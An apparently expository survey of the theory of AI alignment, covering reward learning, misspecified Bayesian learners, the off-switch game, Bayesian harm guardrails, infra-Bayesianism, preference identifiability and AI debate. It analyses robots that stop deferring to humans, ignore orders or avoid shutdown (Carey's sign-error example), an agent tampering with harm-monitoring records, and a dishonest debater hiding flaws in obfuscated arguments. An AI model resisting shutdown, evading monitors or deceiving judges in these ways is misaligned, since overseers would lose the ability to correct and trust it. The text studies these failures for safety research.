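In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that a true reward function exists. They argue that human preferences are often incomplete. For example, someone may rank neither of two careers above the other, and still not rank them when one comes with a slightly higher salary. Assigning each career a single number cannot represent this, because the two careers would need equal numbers, and then the raise would decide between them. They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences vary with context and change over time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interaction with AI systems helps to construct people's preferences. Satisfaction of expressed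 preferences therefore cannot be used to distinguish a system that respects people from one that changes what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward learning only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs among their values. In other cases, they would have the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and align the system with those standards. Even if a reward function exists, inferring it from human choices raises further problems.

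One reply is that designers need much less than a reward function for human values. Skalse and colleagues cite a result that any desired behaviour is optimal under some reward function. If the warehouse owner can specify how the ideal robot behaves, a reward of 1 for behaving exactly that way and 0 for anything else is enough. This answers the objection for an optimal agent, but trained policies usually fall short of the optimum, and this reward gives 0 both to a robot that dents a box and to one that injures a worker. Ranking imperfect policies requires the comparisons between values that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt people can always make.

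The objection weakens the warnings in this section less than the guarantees. If people agree that a recommender has made things worse, it doesn't matter that they could not have ranked every alternative. But Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound is measured in standard deviations of true reward, so it is meaningless if true reward does not exist.

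## Realizability: the truth among the hypotheses

If developers can't write down the right reward function, they can build a system that starts out uncertain about it and learns it from people's behaviour. Such a system needs a set of candidate reward functions, and theorems about it usually assume that the right one is in the set.

After each observation, a Bayesian learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1. The problem is realizable for this learner if the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. A universal prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, but no computer can calculate with it exactly.

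### What a misspecified learner comes to believe

Suppose 60% of the parcels reaching a warehouse are fragile, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 80%, and gives them equal probability at first. After 100 parcels, 60 of them fragile, it favours 80% by about 6,200 to 1. More data will make it more confident, although both hypotheses are false.

With independent data and a finite list of hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Here 60% of parcels are actually fragile, and the divergence is 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis and 0.192 for the 30% one, so the learner settles on 80%. The closest hypothesis may not be the best one to act on, however. If wrapping every parcel in foam pays only when more than 70% are fragile, the learner will wrongly wrap them all, while the 30% hypothesis would have led to the right decision.

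With richer sets of hypotheses, the posterior may not settle on the closest one at any reasonable sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data in which about half the points lie exactly at x = 0, y = 0. For the rest, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is random noise around zero, so the best prediction is y = 0 everywhere. Their learner fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise has the same spread at every x. The flat line is the closest of its hypotheses to the truth and has substantial prior weight. Yet the posterior moved towards more complicated models as the data grew, and its predictions were poor. The same learner did well when trained only on the noisy points.

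This happens because a mixture of complicated curves can give the data a higher probability than any single curve does. Bayesian updating then favors the mixture even when its average predicts y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen remedy this by raising the probability of the data to a power below 1, about 0.4 in this example, so that each observation counts for less. They show the failure by experiment and cite a proof only for a more artificial classification problem. They don't establish how often the failure occurs with real data.

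### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a human and a robot both aim to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown in a very small game of this kind. The robot can take an action worth U to the human, but it is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

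A rational human lets the robot proceed only when U is at least 0, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Taking averages gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring and the right side is the value of the robot's better alternative. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the bad cases.

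The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A robot that already knows U also gains nothing by waiting.

### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring then yields 10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and −10 when it is bad and the human allows it anyway:

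0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is better than acting until the human's error rate e reaches 0.4. If the robot assigns probability p ≥ 1/2 to the action being good, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is therefore better only while e is below 1 − p, so the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% confident the action is good stops deferring once the human errs more than 1% of the time.

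Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. Their human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human in the example errs 27% of the time and deferring is worth 3.3. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × (average increase in the chance of approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

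A robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and the human is responsive. For example, when an autonomous car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, uncertainty and responsiveness are both low, so the car should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of normally distributed beliefs and a particular kind of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who see only part of the situation.

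Designers can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

In a repeated game, the robot also learns from the orders it receives. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove that a robot acting on its average estimate of the human's preferences does at least as well by those preferences, on average, as one that follows every order. The first robot follows every order only if the human is rational. As it learns more about an imperfect human, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. But the proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is right.

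### A prior that excludes the truth

In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −10, suppose the robot's prior rules out −10. The robot then expects 10 from acting and 10(1 − e) from deferring, where e is the chance of human error. It therefore acts whenever e is above zero and treats every objection as a mistake. With e = 0.1, the human gets 2 on average, whereas deferring would have given 5. The robot is still cooperative and still maximizes expected reward. Only its prior has changed, so the conclusion that it will defer depends on realizability.

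Milli and colleagues show a less obvious way that a robot's hypotheses can exclude the truth. Suppose a robot can drive at speeds 1, 2 or 3 and assumes that the owner's reward is proportional to speed, with an unknown positive or negative weight. The best speed is then always 1 or 3. An owner who also cares about breakage may order speed 2, but no weight makes that speed the single best choice, so the robot will disregard the order every time.

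In simulations, robots whose models of human preferences lacked features people cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient and still learned the right preferences. This supports including too many features rather than too few, although designers can add only features they have thought of.

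A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood picks the preferences that make the orders most probable and ignores the prior. Unlike the Bayes-optimal robot, it acts the same even if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is. It also follows a first order whenever some preferences within its model would justify that order, provided the estimated weights are limited to a large but finite size. Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often its estimate from a single order agrees with that order. If they often disagree, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying.

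*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that a similar test would miss. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats them as one. The robot's predictions look perfect during the trial period, but afterward it performs the worse action every time.

Carey's main example is a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. With probability 10%, the robot's reward function wrongly values the bad result at +54. The robot then gambles whatever the human orders, even if the order is to shut down. The error and the bad result coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative however the human plays.

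If the programmers instead hard-code shutdown, the human can order the safe action and stop the robot if it gambles, which is worth 0.9. But the faulty version of the robot will avoid the place where shutdown is possible if it can. One proposed fix gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. In Carey's version, the robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it would reduce its reward even slightly, and avoids shutdown if that would increase its reward even slightly. Carey therefore argues that shutdown should rely on a small module that programmers can verify, not on an error-free prior and reward function.

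Even if the true hypothesis is among those a learner considers, the learner may not be able to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a robot that infers a goal from one action that is optimal under two goals. Suppose the goals are equally likely beforehand, and the action is the only optimal one under the first goal but one of two optimal ones under the second. When a perfectly rational human takes that action, the robot's probability for the first goal rises only from 1/2 to 2/3.

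### Premises about how the robot reasons

The off-switch theorem also relies on the robot being an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, identifies three premises: the robot maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and has perfect access to what people want.

The first two matter because deferring is supposed to be worthwhile for the same reason as free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximizer who is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by learning something for free before deciding. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can rationally refuse free information, because it might mislead them. So can some agents that use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should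 allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. Neth argues that any such doubt makes refusing information optimal in some situations.

For the third premise, Neth considers an assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking.

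Good's theorem still holds in this example, because an assistant that defers commits itself to following Alice's answer before hearing it. If it could hear the answer and then decide, asking would never lower its expected value, but at an error rate of 2% it would still book whatever Alice said.

Neth accepts that an assistant with a reasonable prior is right to book, since a refusal would most likely be a misunderstanding. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably as hard. A robot that stops deferring raises the human's expected reward when its prior is accurate, so the failure of the guarantee is then harmless on average, but it can cause large losses when the prior is wrong, as in Carey's examples.

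Neth poses a more general dilemma for provable safety. Strong assumptions allow useful theorems that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions cover more agents but let us prove little. Assumptions between these extremes might work, but Neth doubts that we know enough about future agents to tell.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayesian reasoning to a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. It considers a learner with many theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

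For i.i.d. data, one theorem concerns the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the harm probability this theory predicts is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough.

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption and holds at every step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The guardrail can therefore rank the theories by posterior probability, keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it, and use the worst prediction among those it keeps. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ.

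Suppose three theories have the following posteriors and predictions:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 90% |

The average prediction is about 1.2%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the bound is 2%. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the bound is 90%. To choose α, developers need a lower limit on the true theory's prior; knowing that the prior is positive is not enough. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005.

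Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a choice between ten actions, with 1,024 possible reward vectors and an "explosion" whenever a reward was too high. With small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Intermediate values of α did about as well as a guardrail using the average prediction. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. The true vector was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

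If the prior gives the true theory no weight, the bound no longer follows. Bengio and colleagues say that for i.i.d. data their posterior result can be adapted by replacing the truth with the theories closest to it in KL divergence. This is sound for a finite list of theories, but Grünwald and van Ommen's example is a reason for caution with larger sets. Even the closest theory may be wrong about harm, because KL divergence measures how well a theory predicts the learner's data, and a theory can predict everyday events well while missing a rare disaster.

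Realizability doesn't solve this problem completely. One theory may predict harm itself, and another may predict whether the monitoring system records harm. While the records are accurate, both make the same predictions, so data cannot distinguish them. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set until then, and if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

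### Infra-Bayesianism

Bengio and colleagues list partial theories of the world as an open problem, partly because such theories might remove the need for a complete and correct one. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism uses partial hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities within the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set.

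*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gives an example of a hypothesis with one recommended action in each state and a lower bound on the expected value of a quantity that combines the reward with the next state. The hypothesis does not restrict the outcomes of other actions, so it can be true even if nobody could describe the whole environment. This weakens the realizability assumption, because the true environment only has to belong to the set of environments allowed by one of the hypotheses. But the agent is guaranteed only the best worst-case reward for that set, which may be much less than the true environment allows.

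In the off-switch example, suppose the robot knows only that the chance of a good action is between 0.3 and 0.9, and that the human errs at most 20% of the time. In the worst case, acting is worth −4, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 10 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1, so the robot defers. A Bayesian robot certain that the chance is 0.9 and the error rate is 20% would act. If the true chance is 0.6 and the true error rate is 20%, deferring is worth 4 and acting is worth 2. But if the robot had to allow for an error rate of 35%, deferring would be worth −0.5 in the worst case, so the robot would switch itself off, even though deferring is actually worth 4.

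Updating also has to change, because if the agent applied Bayes' rule to each distribution, its choice after an observation could conflict with its original plan. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the value of possibilities that the observation ruled out. For example, if a distribution gave probability 0.5 to an outcome worth 10 that did not happen, the agent keeps a weight of 0.5 on what remains and adds a constant of 5. The agent can then carry out the plan that looked best at the start. Since that plan could have ignored any new information, this may avoid the conflict with free information that Neth describes for agents with ranges of probabilities.

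Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent. In their main test, the agent chooses between two actions, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better action also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents do. Regret is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy for someone who knows the world and the agent's expected reward.

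| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the heavy losses of a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but its median regret is about 100 times higher when most worlds are safe. The test doesn't cover the case where the true world is missing from an agent's hypotheses, because even the Bayesian agent that expects 1% of worlds to be risky gives those worlds a positive probability. The infra-Bayesian agent is also protected only because its designers included risky worlds among its possibilities. Worst-case reasoning would not protect it from a trap they had left out.

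The agent can also be too rigid to learn. In another test, one action gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change at every step. The agent always picks the second action, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, even if the first keeps giving more. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could be making the first action look attractive, but in an ordinary environment the agent misses out on reward.

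Their agent handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing states, and its regret bounds still grow in proportion to time. They leave neural networks and large sets of hypotheses to future work. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies how much computation such methods need.

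## Unlimited data and perfect play in value learning and debate

A learner may be unable to pick out the true reward function even if realizability holds. Theorems about identifiability assume unlimited data and describe what the learner still cannot determine. A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if no other reward function would produce the same data. Theorems about debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, assume perfect play instead.

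### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the agent always acts optimally, little follows, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore study a noisy agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/λ). Q is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. The observer knows the action probabilities π exactly, as well as the environment, γ and λ. Even so, the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and find exactly one reward function that fits:

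f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. Behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1.

Suppose a worker in room A or room B stays or switches with equal probability, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Here are two of the reward functions that fit:

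| Action | v = 0 in both rooms | v = 10 in A, 0 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Leave A | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Leave B | −0.69 | −9.69 |

Under the second reward function, the worker gains reward by leaving A but loses reward by coming back, and the two effects cancel. If someone replaces the exit from A with a revolving door that returns the worker to A, the two reward functions no longer predict the same behavior. A worker with the first reward function still uses the door half the time, while a worker with the second uses it 99.99% of the time.

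Observing behavior in a second setting can therefore reveal the reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors or environments identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the settings differ enough. For example, a worker with γ = 0.5 would leave A 50% of the time under the first reward function and 98% under the second. If the settings barely differ, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

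Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the analysis to other data, including comparisons between sequences of actions. They find that noisy comparisons can reveal more about the reward than perfect ones. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, m and 10. A person who never errs ranks them the same way whether m is 1 or 9. A person who errs more often when values are close (with the same kind of noise, and λ = 1) picks the middle outcome over the worst one 73% of the time if m is 1 and 99.99% of the time if m is 9. The value of m determines whether the middle outcome is better than a coin toss between the other two, which is worth 5. However, the noise helps only if it has exactly the assumed form.

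Ambiguity is harmless when all the reward functions consistent with the data lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data, though not perfect comparisons, are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. They may not be enough in a new environment. Suppose a chute sends parcels to two bays with equal probability, and the data show only that using it is worth 1 on average. The rewards could be 1 at both bays, or 21 at the first and −19 at the second. If wear changes the split to 60–40 in favor of the first bay, the chute is still worth 1 under the first set of rewards but 5 under the second.

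The theorem applies to every state and action whose transition probabilities change. For each of these and any number, some reward function fits the original data and gives that number as the expected reward under the new probabilities. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up and can be arbitrarily large. If the rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, moving to a 60–40 split could change the chute's value by at most 0.2.

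### Preferences and planning ability

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the missing link a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A worker who keeps dropping glassware may be clumsy and want it whole, or be skilful and want it broken. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The following explanations always fit:

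- The person is rational and values doing exactly what they do.
- The person always does the worst thing by their own standards, and values the opposite.
- The person has no preferences and acts as they do regardless.

Observing the person in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, because the explanations can match behaviour everywhere.

An agent that acts on the wrong explanation can do great harm. Suppose that under some reward function R, the best policy scores 100 points more than the worst, and that no reward function gives a larger gap. If the agent's policy scores 40 points above the worst, it falls 60 short of the best. Under the opposite reward function, −R, it falls 40 short. For any policy, the two shortfalls add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50. An agent that doesn't know which reward function is right therefore risks losing at least half of the maximum gap,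 whatever policy it follows.

Learning theory often avoids no-free-lunch results by favouring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here. A program for the degenerate account, "this person values doing whatever they do", needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account must also describe how far each bias distorts each choice. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, a prior that halves a program's probability for every extra bit favours the degenerate account by 2^1000 to 1. Their claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by examples of human bias and disagreement about rationality. A stronger part of the argument does not depend on that conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to a program's length, so a learner that favours short programs cannot distinguish what a person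 wants from the opposite.

People often reach similar conclusions about each other's preferences, so they must share assumptions that do not come from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot treats an order to stop as evidence that its action is bad only because it assumes that the human errs less than half the time. If the human erred 80% of the time, the order would be evidence that the action was good.

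Choosing such an assumption risks misspecification. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Researchers can instead try to learn the planner from data, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an empirical study in which this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

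People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero. In general, its behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state, not how it ranks the other actions.

Comparison data have the same problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes raters who pay limited attention and have default leanings. Suppose they choose response A over B 70% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.85. They may value A more by 0.85, or they may value B more by 1 but lean towards A by 1.85 because it is longer. More comparisons of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Raters' choices can also differ from their preferences when they see only part of what the system did.

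### Raters who want different things

A reward model can rank responses wrongly even when every rater judges perfectly by their own standards. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 1 point, 40% prefer B by 10 points, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing a response equal its advantage in reward, therefore gives A a score 0.41 higher than B's. But B is better on average, because the average utility of A relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

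No statistical method can fix this using the comparisons alone. If the second group preferred B by only 1 point, the data would be identical, but A would be better on average by 0.2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result for hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so training removes information that matters a great deal to a minority.

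The example with 60% and 40% depends on raters who never err. If they chose with Bradley–Terry noise, the first group would pick A only 73% of the time, while the second would almost always pick B. A would win about 44% of the comparisons, so the model would correctly rank B first. But noise does not always correct the ranking. If the first group preferred A by 3 points, A would win 57% of noisy comparisons, although B would still be better by 2.2 points on average.

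Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons each response wins. Apart from some unusual distributions, this ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden differences affect every response in the same way. Otherwise, the two rankings may differ. As in any Borda election, raters can also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

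One test of hidden context used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. It measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (one written to get around a model's safety training) above a safe one. The rate was 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness, 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on both. An alternative method estimates a range of scores for each response and penalizes responses whose range includes very low ones. The best version of this method cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

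*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that average utility cannot be recovered from anonymous comparisons, even when choices are noisy, so the learner needs information about who made each choice. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many times each rater must repeat the same comparison. If a rater picks A 90% of the time, the true log-odds are 2.20, and one of the paper's estimators averages 0.80 with a single comparison, 1.72 with five and 2.16 with twenty. The error shrinks so fast that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options.

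That guarantee assumes that the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with known strength and that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user.

### Guarantees from a limited number of comparisons

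A different group of theorems bounds the loss from a finite set of comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound how far a learned policy falls short of the best one. With n comparisons and d features (numbers that describe a response), the shortfall is of order

√((d + log(1/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound. The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the data cover the responses that matter.

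The guarantee does not hold for the most obvious method, which fits the reward model by maximum likelihood and picks the response with the highest estimated reward. For any number of comparisons, Zhu and colleagues can construct a problem where this method loses at least 0.1 in reward on average. Because the estimates are noisy, the highest one tends to be too high, and the error can be large where comparisons are few. Zhu and colleagues instead use a pessimistic method, which marks down responses that are rare in the data.

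*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) obtains a guarantee with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, but the guarantee also depends on how well the data cover the policies involved. Researchers disagree about whether such coverage is realistic. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that it is, because human feedback usually refines a strong model, which stays close to where it started. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) argues that strict coverage of the features often fails in practice, which makes it impossible to identify the reward exactly. The first argument is reasonable for light training, but weaker when developers optimize hard enough to take the model far from its starting point.

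More data cannot make up for the other assumptions being false. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that fitting a linear layer on top of a neural network does not show that the true reward is linear in the network's features, and that if it isn't, the resulting error may not vanish with more data. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a related lower bound. If raters' labels deviate from the true preferences by a total of ω over training, any learner has worst-case regret of order ω, up to logarithmic factors, however many raters label each comparison.

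### Debate between perfect players

Human feedback also becomes unreliable when answers are too complicated for people to judge. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human picks the winner. Their main theorem, from complexity theory, states that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any question that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long the computation took.

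Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the first player can force a win in a board game with 10 legal moves per turn and 30 turns. There are 10³⁰ possible games, far too many to check, but if the debaters play each other, the judge has to watch only one. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will win whatever the opponent does. The judge needs to know only the rules, but the honest debater may need to search a huge number of positions to play perfectly.

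The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. Without this assumption, a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in a December 2020 post on the Alignment Forum.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can show that x is composite without finding its factors. Debater A claims that x is prime. To support this, A divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into, say, 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. Debater B knows that A is wrong but cannot tell which claim is false without factoring x, and a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

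If the judge accepts arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw, A wins even though x is not prime. If the judge rejects them, an honest debater making the same argument loses when x really is prime. The judge could avoid this problem by running a fast primality test, but many hard questions have no such test. Assuming unlimited computation removes the problem, because B could then find a factor of x.

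### Repairs for limited debaters

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. In the paper's example of a legal contract, a human rater would see only a fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

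In a simple version of the idea, debaters A and B dispute the sum of 1,048,576 numbers. A states the total and the total of each half. B picks a half whose total is wrong, and A must split that half the same way. After 20 rounds, they disagree about one number, which the judge can look up. Both debaters add up about a million numbers, but the judge checks only one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also covers human judgements that vary randomly.

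But the honest debater must be able to carry out an explicit computation whose steps a human could check. A system may know an answer without being able to do this. For example, B knows that x is composite but cannot search every range.

In prover-estimator debate, A (the prover) still divides the question into smaller claims, but B (the estimator) gives a probability that each one is true instead of having to find the false one. In the prime-number example, B can say 99.9% for each range. A can challenge an estimate as too high or too low. Suppose, as a simplification, that A gains the difference between the truth and the estimate when it challenges in the right direction and loses the difference otherwise. Challenging an estimate as too low then wins 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001, for an average of zero. A cannot do better unless it can find the false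 claim. The estimates also imply that on average one of the thousand claims is false, so the judge has no reason to accept that x is prime.

This argument holds only if A is no better than B at finding the flaw. If A had made x by multiplying two primes, it would know which range was false, and the calculation above would no longer apply.

The protocol also requires arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the answer to the main question by much. An argument that depends on the average of 1,000 claims is stable, since lowering every probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers the average by the same amount. An argument that requires all 1,000 claims to be true is unstable, since the same change raises the expected number of false claims from 0 to 1. An honest debater must therefore find a stable argument as well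 as a correct answer. Even if x is prime, the argument from ranges is unstable, so the honest debater must find another. The theorem does not cover true answers that have only unstable arguments.

Li (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, gives a new protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do better on any of them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by other researchers, develops protocols in which a single AI system, instead of two debaters, proves its answer to a verifier that asks it questions.

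### From equilibrium to training

All these theorems describe an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing its strategy. Training adjusts both debaters step by step and may not reach it. In a simple game, A controls a number x and B controls a number y. A's score is xy and B's is −xy, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player moves its number in the direction that raises its own score, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1y to x while subtracting 0.1x from y. Each player keeps responding to the other's latest position, so the point (x, y) spirals outwards. Its distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

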